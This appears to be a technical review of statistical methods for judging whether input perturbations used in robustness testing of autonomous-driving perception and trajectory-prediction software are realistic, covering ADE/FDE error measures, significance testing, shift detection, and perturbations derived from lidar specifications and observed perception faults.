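# Statistical tests of whether input perturbations are valid for robustness testing of driving perception and prediction

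## Perturbation testing of driving software and the question of validity

Perturbation testing measures how well driving software copes with imperfect or unfamiliar input. Engineers take an input such as a camera image or a laser scan, make a controlled change called a perturbation, run the software on both versions and compare the results. They rely on this method because heavy rain, glare and sensor faults are hard to capture on the road and rare in recorded data sets. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, assembled 72 perturbations, 41 for cameras and 31 for laser scanners. They tested these on recorded data and also injected perturbations into the live sensor streams of a self-driving Volkswagen Passat on a public street.

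Poor performance on a perturbed input matters only if that input could occur on the road. One statistical check is to compare the software's errors on perturbed and unperturbed inputs with a significance test. The tester treats the result as evidence about whether the perturbed inputs are realistic.

### From laser scan to driving plan

A laser scanner (lidar) on a self-driving vehicle sweeps the surroundings and returns a cloud of points. Each point has a position in three dimensions and a reflectance, which is the strength of the returning light (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*). A detector, usually a neural network, turns the cloud into a list of boxes, one for each object it finds. A tracker then matches the boxes from one scan to the next to build a history of each object's positions. Detection and tracking together make up perception.

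Next, a predictor takes the other car's history, usually with a map and the histories of other road users, and forecasts where that car will be over the next few seconds. The lengths of the history and forecast vary by data set. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, list 2 seconds of history and 6 of forecast for nuScenes, and 1 and 8 seconds for the Waymo Open Dataset. Finally, a planner uses the forecast to choose the vehicle's path and speed, for example braking if the other car is forecast to enter its lane. Some newer systems merge these steps and go straight from sensor data to a path or a steering command.

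Detection errors carry over into prediction. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, shifted laser points by at most 2 cm, which is within the stated accuracy of common scanners. The number of obstacles detected changed by up to 17.5%, and some bounding boxes moved by more than 10 cm. The researchers then fed box displacements like those they had observed to the predictor Trajectron++. Most forecasts moved by less than 0.3 m, too little to matter for a 1.6 m wide car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane, which has 1 m to spare on each side. In one extreme case, a box displacement of almost 6 m moved a car's forecast position from its lane onto the sidewalk.

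A perturbation can enter at any point before the forecast:

- **Camera image:** noise, blur, darkening or artificial rain.
- **Laser scan:** shifted or missing points. To imitate fog, Lambertenghi and colleagues keep a point at distance *d* with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. With α at 0.01 per metre, 74% of points survive at 30 m and 37% at 100 m.
- **Object list:** missed objects and misplaced boxes, both of which *RealTraj* (2024) covers for pedestrians.
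- **Object history:** gaps, exchanged identities or noisy positions. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, add random noise to recorded histories to imitate sensor and perception errors.

Where a perturbation enters the software determines which parts the test covers. Altering the scan tests the whole chain, while altering the history tests only the predictor. Altering the history is still useful because, as Wang and colleagues point out, prediction benchmarks usually assume flawless perception.

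*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as a predictor's ability to give consistent forecasts when its input changes slightly. The survey separates natural robustness, which concerns changes that respect vehicle physics and normal driving, from adversarial robustness, which concerns worst-case changes that an attacker searches for.

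### Measuring the error of a forecast

Two measures dominate the field. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast and a reference path, averaged over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For a forecast with positions p̂₁ to p̂_T and a reference with positions p₁ to p_T:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

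In this example, a car drives straight ahead at 10 m per second. The table gives its position after one, two and three seconds, in metres forward and metres to the left, and two invented forecasts of that position.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| True path | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) |
| Unperturbed forecast | (10, 0.5) | (20, 1.0) | (30, 1.5) |
| Perturbed forecast | (10, −0.5) | (20, −1.0) | (30, −1.5) |

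The unperturbed forecast misses the true path by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m, so its ADE is (0.5 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.0 m and its FDE is 1.5 m. The perturbed forecast misses by the same distances on the other side, so it has the same ADE and FDE, and the perturbation appears to have no effect when error is measured against the true path. Measured against the unperturbed forecast, the perturbed forecast is off by 1, 2 and 3 m, which gives an ADE of 2.0 m and an FDE of 3.0 m.

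Studies compare perturbed forecasts with either the true path or the unperturbed forecast. Error against the true path measures accuracy, so a rise means the perturbation made the forecasts worse. Distance from the unperturbed forecast measures sensitivity, which is how far the perturbation moved the output, for better or worse. Pham and colleagues use the unperturbed forecast, so their ADE figures don't measure accuracy.

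In real data, a perturbation can shift many forecasts noticeably while barely changing their mean accuracy. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a model that forecasts the vehicle's own path from camera images, on 1,996 driving clips. When they dimmed the images to 40% brightness, ADE against the true path rose only from 2.00 m to 2.05 m, but in 51.7% of clips the forecast moved more than 5 m from the unperturbed one. This distance is the square root of the summed squared distances over all 64 points of the path, not an average, so a steady offset of about 0.6 m is enough to reach 5 m.

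In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) deleted road users that human labelers had judged irrelevant to the driver and scored the best of six forecasts in each scene. For one predictor, the mean error against the true path rose by 0.019 m, from 0.376 to 0.395 m. The mean absolute change per scene was 0.141 m, about seven times as large, because the error fell in many scenes and rose in others. They also compared the perturbed and unperturbed forecasts directly, reasoning that the recorded path is only one of several correct ways to drive.

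### What makes a perturbation valid

A perturbation is valid if the altered input could occur in the intended driving conditions and its correct answer is still known. "Realistic" refers only to whether the input could occur.

Other authors use these words differently. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) counts an input as valid if a human expert can confidently label it, so a doctored photograph of a dog can be valid even if it looks unrealistic. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) instead counts an image as invalid if nobody could observe it in the real world.

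Some perturbations do not change the correct answer but are unrealistic. For example, the camera set of Lambertenghi and colleagues includes zigzag patterns drawn across the image. The recorded steering is still correct because the road has not moved, but no weather or ordinary lens fault produces such patterns.

The opposite failure, in which the scene is realistic but the recorded answer is wrong, is easier to miss. Suppose an engineer deletes a pedestrian who was crossing in front of the vehicle. The new scene is realistic because empty crossings are common, but the driver braked for that pedestrian, so the recorded path still includes a stop that is no longer right. To avoid this, Roelofs and colleagues had five people label each scene and counted a road user as relevant if any of them thought so.

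Altered histories can cause the same problem. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that turned left in the recording. After the perturbation, its position and speed may make that turn physically impossible. A predictor that forecasts no left turn is then right, but its forecast is marked wrong because it differs from the recorded path.

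Whether a shifted position is valid therefore depends on what the shift represents. If it represents a measurement error, the car still drove as recorded, and its recorded future is still the correct reference. If it represents a car that drove differently, the recorded future may not follow from the new past. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (2023) similarly distinguishes perturbations that simulate plausible but unrecorded situations from perturbations that degrade the input, typically with noise.

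A perturbed image can look valid even though its correct answer has changed. Riccio and Tonella showed the output of five image generators to 220 assessors. For photographs of house numbers, on average 38% of the images that people accepted as valid still showed the original digit. With one generator, people accepted 90% of the images, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Sensor noise is less likely than an image generator to change the correct answer, but deleting road users or altering their histories can also change it.

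Invalid perturbations cause false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no customer will meet or on forecasts that were correct all along. They may then retrain the software on perturbed examples, which often lowers accuracy on clean data, according to Hagenus and colleagues. That loss may be acceptable if the software drives better in fog, but it brings no benefit if the perturbation never occurs. The loss can be avoided, since Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained a steering model on perturbed images and improved its handling of rain and glare without harming its normal performance.

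False comfort, which arises when software passes a perturbation that is milder or simpler than the real fault, is more dangerous. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they perturbed each frame independently, while real sensor degradation is correlated over time. A tracker that averages over several frames can smooth out independent noise but cannot remove a persistent offset, so passing a test with independent noise is little evidence that the tracker can handle an offset.

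### Significance testing

Suppose errors are slightly larger on the perturbed inputs. The perturbation may be responsible, or the test set may happen to contain cases whose errors increased. A significance test measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least this large.

In an invented example, a data set holds 2,000 vehicles, with 20 in each of 100 scenes. For each vehicle, the tester computes the final displacement error (FDE) against the true path with and without the perturbation, then takes the difference. The differences have a mean of 0.02 m and a standard deviation of 0.40 m.

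The test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement it tries to reject. Here this is that the perturbation leaves the mean error unchanged. The tester then condenses the data into one number, the test statistic. A common choice is the mean change divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases:

$$\frac{0.02}{0.40/\sqrt{2000}} \approx 2.24$$

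If the null hypothesis holds, this statistic lies between about −2 and 2 in 95% of repetitions. The p-value, here about 0.025, is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. It is commonly misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the 2,000 changes are independent, but vehicles in one scene share the same traffic and road, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

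Before looking at the data, the tester fixes a threshold, usually 0.05. If the p-value is below it, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result statistically significant. A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the threshold sets its probability. A Type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis.

Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a stated size. If the true mean change were 0.02 m, a test on 2,000 independent vehicles with this spread would detect it about 61% of the time. With 200 vehicles, power would be about 11%, so a non-significant result would be likely whether or not the perturbation had an effect.

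Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results show how the spread of the changes in error affects the p-value. Darkening the images raised ADE against the true path by 0.05 m (p = 0.058), and light fog raised it by 0.06 m (p = 0.006). The increases are nearly equal, but their p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold, probably because fog disturbed the forecasts less erratically. Fog moved 18.1% of them by more than 5 m on the whole-path measure, compared with 51.7% for darkness.

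### The check

The tester picks a perturbation and a set of cases, runs the same software on each case with and without the perturbation, and measures the error both times against a stated reference path. The null hypothesis is that the perturbation leaves the errors unchanged. The tester compares the p-value from a significance test with a threshold fixed in advance and treats the result as evidence for or against the realism of the perturbation. Because the test measures only the software's errors, the tester needs a separate argument to draw a conclusion about the realism of the inputs. That argument depends on what the perturbed inputs are compared with.

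## Choosing what to compare the perturbed inputs with

Testers usually compare each perturbed input with its own unperturbed original. The argument that links this comparison to realism has four steps:

1. Engineers train the software on recordings of real driving.
2. A trained model makes larger errors on inputs that are unlike its training data.
3. An unrealistic perturbation produces inputs unlike the training data, so it should change the errors.
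4. If the error distribution stays the same, there is no sign that the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. If it shifts a long way, the tester has a warning that they may be unrealistic.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the second step to justify monitors that reject unfamiliar inputs while a system is running. That step is usually true of neural networks, but not always. The third step wrongly treats "unrealistic" and "unfamiliar" as the same thing. Snow is unfamiliar to a model trained only on Californian roads, but it is realistic.

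An unchanged error distribution is stronger evidence that a perturbation is realistic when fewer unrealistic perturbations leave the errors unchanged. Suppose that 80% of realistic perturbations and 40% of unrealistic ones leave them unchanged (both figures are invented). A tester who began with even odds and then saw unchanged errors should put the chance that the perturbation is realistic at two in three. If the model is so robust that 90% of both kinds leave its errors unchanged, the result is no evidence either way. The check therefore becomes less informative about realism as the model becomes more robust.

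### Detecting unfamiliar data from a model's outputs

The check resembles an established way of detecting data shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. Images have too many dimensions to compare directly and reliably, so researchers often compare the model's outputs instead.

*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) describes a test of this kind for image classifiers. The test uses confidence, the score a classifier gives the label it chooses, so it doesn't need the correct labels. An operator first runs the classifier on images from normal conditions and records the distribution of confidence values. Later, the operator compares the confidence values from each new batch of images with that record using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The system raises an alarm if the gap exceeds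 a preset threshold.

The researchers tried this on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The new images either showed one of ten kinds of animal outside those categories or came from video. With batches of 1,000 images and a false alarm rate of 1%, the test detected every new source every time. Tests based on mean confidence were much less reliable. A test for a drop in the mean never raised an alarm for bobcats, because the classifiers were more confident about bobcats than about familiar images. The same could happen with forecast errors, which is a reason to compare whole distributions as well as means.

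In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of condensing images before testing for a shift. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs with noise, rotation and other changes. The best method overall ran Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the outputs of a classifier trained on the original data. With 10,000 images, it detected 79% of the shifts, compared with 72% for tests on the raw pixels.

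These results support the idea that unfamiliar inputs tend to change a model's outputs. But many different inputs lead to the same output, so the method can miss shifts that leave the outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues suspected that such shifts would be very rare unless someone engineered them, but their method detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. When Sun and Lampert added noise with a standard deviation of 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, two of their five classifiers showed no detectable change in confidence. One of those two was also more confident about images of random black and white pixels than about real photographs, and it labelled every one of the random images a window screen.

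The method also flags data that are entirely real. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open, and comparing the two groups directly gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not harm the classifier.

Shift detection is for operators who do not know whether their inputs have changed. The realism check does not need to detect a change, because the tester made it on purpose. The check also uses errors, which measure harm, instead of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues treat whether a shift exists and how it affects accuracy as separate questions, and comparing errors answers only the second.

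Later work distinguishes more sharply between unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, because detecting unfamiliar inputs well can give a false impression of safety. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that some unfamiliar data are harmless and some familiar data are dangerous. If so, neither a rise in error nor its absence reliably shows whether an input is familiar, let alone realistic. Most of this evidence comes from image classification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that very few monitoring techniques exist even for object detection, so applying the argument to traffic forecasts is a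 further extrapolation.

### Two ways the argument fails

Comparing a model's errors before and after a perturbation cannot reveal an impossible input if the model does not use the altered feature. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* includes a simple model that assumes each road user will keep its current velocity. The researchers removed the map, removed all but the latest observation and turned the recorded heading by 90 degrees. The simple model's error against the true path was 8.83 m every time, because it uses none of the removed or altered information.

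The same three changes had large effects on MultiPath++, a neural network that does use the information. The figures are ADE against the true path, counting only the model's best forecast for each road user.

| Change to the input | Constant velocity | MultiPath++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 m | 1.34 m |
| Map removed | 8.83 m | 2.30 m |
| Only the latest observation kept | 8.83 m | 2.49 m |
| Heading turned by 90 degrees | 8.83 m | 20.70 m |

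The researchers then retrained MultiPath++ on a mixture of original recordings and recordings with the wrong heading. The retrained model's error was 1.33 m with the correct heading and 1.31 m with the wrong one. The check would have flagged this perturbation before the retraining but not after, although the perturbation was just as realistic. The check's result depends on what the model has learned, and engineers can make any input familiar by training on it.

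The argument also fails when an input is real but hard. A laser scan recorded in fog is realistic by definition, but it may have so few points on distant cars that the tracker detects them late. The benchmark's researchers had seen late detection in their own vehicle, along with missing maps and noisy headings. When they simulated late detection by keeping only the latest observation, the errors of the three neural networks rose by 83% to 185%. A tester who took that rise as a sign that the input was unrealistic would dismiss a fault that occurs on the road. Ferreira and colleagues list fog, snow and darkness among the conditions that training data cannot fully cover, so hard but real inputs are likely to be common.

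A fall in error doesn't show that a perturbed input is realistic either. Many of the benchmark's individual forecasts improved without the map, but that doesn't make a missing map more realistic than a present one.

### Why the check can become circular

Suppose a team accepts a perturbation only if it leaves the software's errors unchanged. With the original MultiPath++, the team would discard all three changes in the table, including the ones most likely to reveal a weakness. MultiPath++ would then pass the robustness test, as would any other software tested this way, because the team would already have removed every perturbation the software could fail.

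The rule also distorts comparisons between models. It would keep all three perturbations for the constant-velocity model, which would then appear robust to them, and none for MultiPath++. Yet even without its map, MultiPath++ has errors about a quarter as large as the constant-velocity model's. Small data sets also give the test less power, so more perturbations pass, and a team that wants a long list of "realistic" perturbations has an incentive to test on few cases.

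One remedy is to use the test only to decide what to inspect. If the errors rise significantly, the tester looks at the cases with the largest increases. If those inputs could occur on the road, the tester keeps the perturbation and records a weakness in the software. Sun and Lampert do something similar in shift detection, where they attach a few suspicious images to each alarm so that a person can look for the cause. The test misses impossible inputs that don't change the model's errors, so the tester should also inspect a random sample of the perturbations that left the errors unchanged.

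Another remedy is to run several models. If only one of them gets worse, the cause is probably a weakness in that model. For example, Pham and colleagues removed about one point in 10,000 from the laser returns of labelled obstacles. Three of their five detectors found exactly as many obstacles as before, but the number found by the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system, changed by 2.5%. If every model gets worse, the perturbation may be unrealistic, or it may have destroyed information that any model would need.

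Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share a design. All three neural networks in the benchmark did badly with the wrong heading, with errors about 4.5 to 15 times as large as before. The researchers had prepared the data for all three by rotating the whole scene to match the road user's heading, so one wrong angle turned the entire scene for every network. Because the three failures had a common cause, they provide little more evidence about the perturbation than a single failure would.

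The most complete remedy is to judge realism on evidence that does not involve the model under test. Schumann and colleagues checked whether a car could physically have driven the altered histories. One attack moved positions by no more than 0.77 m on average, but the resulting histories had an average acceleration of 53 m/s², more than five times that of gravity, compared with 0.5 m/s² in the original data. Their average curvature corresponded to a turning radius of about 5 cm. ADE against the true path rose from 0.12 m to 4.05 m, so the error check would also have correctly flagged these histories. The physical check flags them without running a predictor, and it would still work on a predictor that happened to resist the attack. Once a tester has established realism this way, a rise in error counts only as a weakness in the software.

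### Four possible references

The tester can also change what the perturbed inputs are compared with. Four references are available, and each leads to a different conclusion.

**Unperturbed inputs** are the easiest reference to obtain and the most common in driving research. For laser scans, Lambertenghi and colleagues take the objects detected in the unaltered scan as the baseline, then measure what share of them the software still detects after the perturbation and how far their boxes move. Because the scenes are identical, any consistent difference comes from the perturbation. The comparison shows how strongly the software reacts but does not show what happens on real roads.

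**Repeated runs on the same input.** Some software gives different results each time it runs on the same data, so a reader needs to know how much its output normally varies to judge whether a change is large. Pham and colleagues ran each detector five times on every version of their data. PointPillar gave identical results every time, while the number of obstacles PointRCNN detected varied by four to seven. When they removed the single points described above, PointRCNN's count changed by 17, which is more than its normal variation, but not by a wide margin.

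Comparing with unperturbed runs matters most for measures that cannot be negative, such as the mean absolute change in error per scene, which Jost and colleagues use, as Roelofs and colleagues did. If a predictor's output is partly random, this average is above zero even when the input is unchanged. A test of whether it exceeds zero would then always give a significant result with enough data. The tester should instead compare the average for perturbed inputs with the average for pairs of unperturbed runs.

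Perturbed inputs can be compared with repeated real measurements of the same scene. If a parked vehicle scans a still street a hundred times, the small differences between the point clouds are real sensor variation. The tester can measure how much the software's errors vary across these scans and compare that with the effect of artificial noise. If the artificial noise has a much larger effect, it is probably too strong or has the wrong pattern.

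Moving traffic never repeats exactly, so this reference suits sensor noise better than changes in behaviour. It also covers only the conditions during the recording, so a hundred scans taken on a clear day include no fog. Lambertenghi and colleagues apply a related idea to whole drives. They drove a route three times without perturbations, built a reference region from the three paths and measured how far each perturbed drive strayed sideways from that region. Three drives show only roughly how much normal driving varies, but using them avoids counting a perturbed drive as abnormal just because it differs from a single recording.

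The tester can compare perturbed inputs with real degraded data, such as errors under artificial fog with errors in recordings from real fog. This avoids the circularity, because a perturbation that makes driving harder can still pass if the real condition is equally hard. In an invented example, the mean FDE against the true path is 1.50 m on clear scans, 1.90 m on the same scans with artificial fog and 1.92 m on scans from real fog. The 0.40 m increase under artificial fog looks suspicious when compared only with the clear scans, but it almost matches the 0.42 m increase under real fog.

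Recordings made in real fog usually show different scenes from the clear recordings to which artificial fog is added. Drivers slow down in fog, and slower cars are easier to forecast, so the forecast errors can differ even if the artificial fog is perfect. The errors can also match by accident if the artificial fog is too thick and the roads in the real fog recordings are simple. The tester should match the two sets of recordings by speed, traffic and road type as closely as possible.

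The table shows what each result means.

| Reference | Significant difference | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed inputs | The perturbation affects the errors. The inputs may be unrealistic, or realistic but hard. | The test found no effect. The model may be robust or may ignore the altered feature, or the test may lack power. |
| Repeated runs on the same input | The effect differs from the software's own random variation. Realism remains open. | The tester cannot distinguish the effect from random variation. Realism remains open. |
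| Repeated real measurements of the same scene | The perturbation does not act like ordinary sensor variation. It may still match a rarer condition. | The effect is compatible with ordinary sensor variation, at least for this model. |
| Real degraded data | The perturbation is stronger, weaker or different in kind from the real condition, or the scenes differ. | The effect is compatible with the real condition, at least for this model. |

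Only the last two references contain real variation in the input, so only they provide direct evidence about realism. They also reverse the result the tester hopes for, because a realistic perturbation should not differ from real data. But a test on a small or noisy data set can fail to detect a difference even when one exists. To claim a match, the tester needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

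Even if artificial and real fog are proven to lead to the same errors, they could do so for different reasons. For example, one might hide distant cars while the other blurs nearby ones. The match is less likely to be a coincidence if it also holds for a different model, or for near and distant cars separately.

### How driving studies word their conclusions

Hagenus and colleagues identified 17 papers on evaluating or improving the robustness of trajectory prediction. Perturbing the data was the most common approach, and most of the papers measured the result with average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE). But no driving study appears to have used a significance test on such errors to decide whether a perturbation was realistic.

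Researchers who compare errors draw conclusions about the software instead. Priyadershi and Frtunikj present the rise in ADE as a measure of robustness, and Jost and colleagues present the change in error as a measure of sensitivity. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* reports "performance degradation" and warns that this figure will not represent what happens in a vehicle unless the perturbations do. All three studies need evidence other than the errors to show that their perturbations are realistic.

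The closest published example is *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications*, the 2025 version of Pham, Yang and Yang's laser study. They used a z-test, which compares means, to compare their perturbed point clouds with clouds containing the Gaussian noise of an earlier benchmark, and obtained z = −62.0 and p < 0.001. They conclude that their perturbations differ significantly from the earlier ones and therefore add something new to existing tests. This is reasonable, but the p-value does not show which set is closer to reality. A scan contains more than 100,000 points, and if the test counted each point as a separate case, even a trivial difference would be significant. Pham and colleagues base their claim that the perturbations are realistic on the accuracy figures in sensor specifications and on earlier measurements of how an object's colour affects the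 number of laser points it returns.

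## Deriving perturbations from sensor specifications and observed perception errors

Basing each perturbation on what engineers know about real sensors and perception errors gives a tester evidence of realism before running the software. A single number is rarely enough to define a realistic perturbation. For example, "accurate to 2 cm" gives the size of a laser scanner's error, but the tester also needs to know whether neighbouring points shift together, whether the error grows with distance and how long it lasts.

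### Perturbations from sensor specifications

SORBET, the framework that Pham and colleagues built from scanner manuals and earlier measurements, imitates a scanner that is working normally, not one in fog or with a fault. The perturbations are:

- **Range error:** points move by at most 2 cm. The shifts affect the whole scan or only the labelled obstacles. In one version, all the shifted points on an obstacle move in the same direction, as they would with a calibration error.
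- **False returns:** one point in 10,000 disappears.
- **Surface colour:** an obstacle loses 60% of its points, to imitate a change from white to black, or gains 67%, to imitate a more reflective surface.
- **Distance-dependent error:** points on an obstacle move by an amount that depends on its distance, following the precision figures for the Ouster OS2 scanner.

The manual for the Velodyne HDL-64E, which recorded the test data, gives a range accuracy of 5 cm, while the paper that introduced the data gives 2 cm. Pham and colleagues chose 2 cm because any problem at 2 cm would only get worse at 5 cm. That choice suits a study that looks for weaknesses, but a tester who wants to show that a detector is robust should use 5 cm, since passing at 2 cm leaves the larger error untested.

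A perturbation can also misrepresent the specification it is derived from. Range accuracy describes errors along the laser beam, but SORBET moves points along fixed axes, so many of them also shift across the beam. A false return is a point where no object exists, but SORBET simulates it by deleting points at random, which is closer to a missed return.

The figures for surface colour have the weakest support. Pham and colleagues could not find measured percentages for each colour and material, so they based their assumptions on an earlier study of colour. Their two values are not inverses of each other. An object that loses 60% of its points needs a 150% gain to recover them, while a 67% gain reverses only a 40% loss.

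Recorded scans already contain the scanner's own error. If that error has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the tester adds independent noise of the same size, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 cm. The perturbed scan is noisier than the scanner's normal output.

The researchers applied one perturbation at a time to 3,769 frames from KITTI, a public driving data set, and ran five detectors on the original and perturbed frames. The table gives the change in the number of obstacles detected. For the 2 cm shifts, it shows the largest result from the three noise distributions they tried.

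| Detector | Whole scan shifted by up to 2 cm | One point in 10,000 removed | 60% of obstacle points removed | 67% of obstacle points added | Distance-dependent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 6.4% | 0% | 15.0% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| TED | 3.1% | 0% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Apollo | 6.8% | 2.5% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% |

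Removing 60% of the points had the largest effect on every detector, so the study's highest figure, 23.5% fewer obstacles detected, comes from the perturbation whose size is least certain. The 2 cm shifts are better documented and still changed every detector's obstacle count by at least 3%. TED was the least affected, but TED and Voxel R-CNN detect only cars, which are larger and easier to find than pedestrians.

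Apollo is sensitive to single points because its detector adds up a confidence score over all the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low. Losing one or two points can push a borderline obstacle below the threshold.

### Carrying detection errors into prediction

A predictor needs several consecutive frames, but KITTI's frames are not consecutive. Pham and colleagues therefore measured detection errors on KITTI and added them to object histories from another data set, nuScenes:

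1. They measured how far the perturbations moved Apollo's boxes along two horizontal axes, using only obstacles within 10 m of the vehicle.
2. They took the quartiles of these displacements. They also took values from among the outliers, which lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles.
3. They added each displacement to the labelled positions of road users in 150 nuScenes scenes, either in every frame or in every third frame. In a separate test they imitated a dropped frame by replacing one position with the position from the frame before.
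4. They ran the predictor Trajectron++ on the original and altered histories and measured the distance between the two forecasts along each axis.

The timing of an error mattered as well as its size. When the researchers applied to every frame an outlier displacement of 0.34 m along one axis and 0.58 m along the other, even the most affected 1% of forecasts moved by only those distances. The whole history moved together, so the road user's apparent speed and direction did not change. When they applied the same displacement to every third frame, the ends of the most affected forecasts moved by 0.67 m and 0.77 m, probably because each jump looked like a change of speed.

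The dropped frame had a much larger effect. FDE against the unperturbed forecast averaged 1.24 m along one axis and 1.11 m along the other, and for the most affected 1% it reached 9.77 m and 8.41 m. The 9.77 m figure therefore comes from the dropped frame, not from moving laser points by 2 cm, and it depends on how the researchers imitated the missing frame. The labels in nuScenes are half a second apart, and a car driving at 10 m per second covers 5 m in that time. Repeating the car's old position puts it 5 m behind its true position and makes it appear to have stopped. At ten frames per second, the same fault would put it only 1 m behind. Many trackers also fill a gap by extrapolating the object's earlier motion, which would reduce the error further.

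The researchers repeated the experiment with Apollo's own predictor in a simulator, using one car in a neighbouring lane. Displacements of 6 cm and 2 cm in every frame moved the end of the forecast by 21.79 m along the direction of travel, but displacements of 5.90 m and 3.16 m moved it by only 0.36 m. Variation between simulation runs may explain why the much larger displacements had a much smaller effect, since the researchers describe the simulator as unstable. They ran the unperturbed simulation 20 times but list its deviation as zero, so readers cannot compare the effects with normal variation.

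The transfer from KITTI to nuScenes is a weakness of this method. The KITTI scanner has 64 laser beams and the nuScenes scanner has 32, so the same car returns fewer points in nuScenes and a detector would probably make larger errors. The displacements also come only from obstacles within 10 m, but the researchers applied them to road users at any distance. Because KITTI's frames are not consecutive, they can't show how long an error lasts, so the researchers relied on judgement in choosing between perturbing every frame, every third frame and a single frame.

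The test also starts from positions that are too favourable to the predictor. Pham and colleagues measured how far perturbations moved Apollo's detected boxes, then added that movement to perfectly labelled positions. Even without perturbation, the detected boxes typically overlapped the labelled boxes by only 70% to 80% (shared volume divided by combined volume). The test leaves out this error and the obstacles that the detector missed altogether, although missed obstacles were the perturbations' main effect on detection.

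Some of the measured displacements may not come from the perturbations either. When the researchers removed one point in 10,000, Apollo's boxes moved by more than 10 cm for 12.5% of the obstacles, compared with at most 16% when they shifted the whole scan. Removing at most two points from an obstacle is unlikely to have moved so many boxes, so much of this movement is probably normal variation between runs.

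The researchers also assumed that the displacements follow a normal distribution, but their figures don't fit one. Along one axis the quartiles are −4 cm and 0 cm. A normal distribution with those quartiles has a standard deviation of about 3 cm, which puts the largest displacement, 5.90 m, almost 200 standard deviations from the mean. The quartiles are still usable because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution. But a tester who drew errors from the fitted normal distribution would almost never get one larger than 15 cm. Drawing at random from the measured displacements avoids this problem.

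### Faults seen in a deployed vehicle

Running a predictor in a real vehicle reveals faults that no data sheet lists. *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* bases its perturbations on such faults, including missing maps, late detections and wrong headings. The paper criticises other studies for adding noise without explaining how they chose its parameters.

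Experience led the benchmark's developers to simulate late detection by keeping only an object's latest observation, because a car that has just been detected has no earlier ones. Researchers often delete random observations from the object's history instead, which leaves earlier observations for the predictor to use. Keeping only the latest observation did the most harm to MotionCNN, a network that receives the scene as an image without current speeds and has to infer them from past positions.

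Seeing a fault on the road proves that it occurs but does not establish its size or frequency. The researchers had seen larger heading errors than they expected, but they chose 90 degrees as an extreme case and do not report the distribution of errors in their vehicle. The very large forecast errors that followed therefore show the effect of an extreme fault, not a typical one. To set a typical size, the tester needs a log of the size and duration of each heading error.

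Removing the map completely is not always the worst case. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-made maps in nuScenes with empty maps and with maps that neural networks had drawn from sensor data. They scored each predictor from 0 to 1, counting a forecast as correct only if the object's detected position was within 2 m of its true position and the forecast ended within 4 m of the true path's end.

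| Map given to the predictor | AgentFormer | LaPred |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.388 | 0.760 |
| Empty | 0.057 | 0.239 |
| Drawn by a network | 0.028 to 0.034 | 0.302 |

AgentFormer did worse with an imperfect map than with no map, while LaPred did better. Testing only with the map removed could therefore underestimate the effect of an imperfect map.

### Comparing synthetic noise with real perception errors

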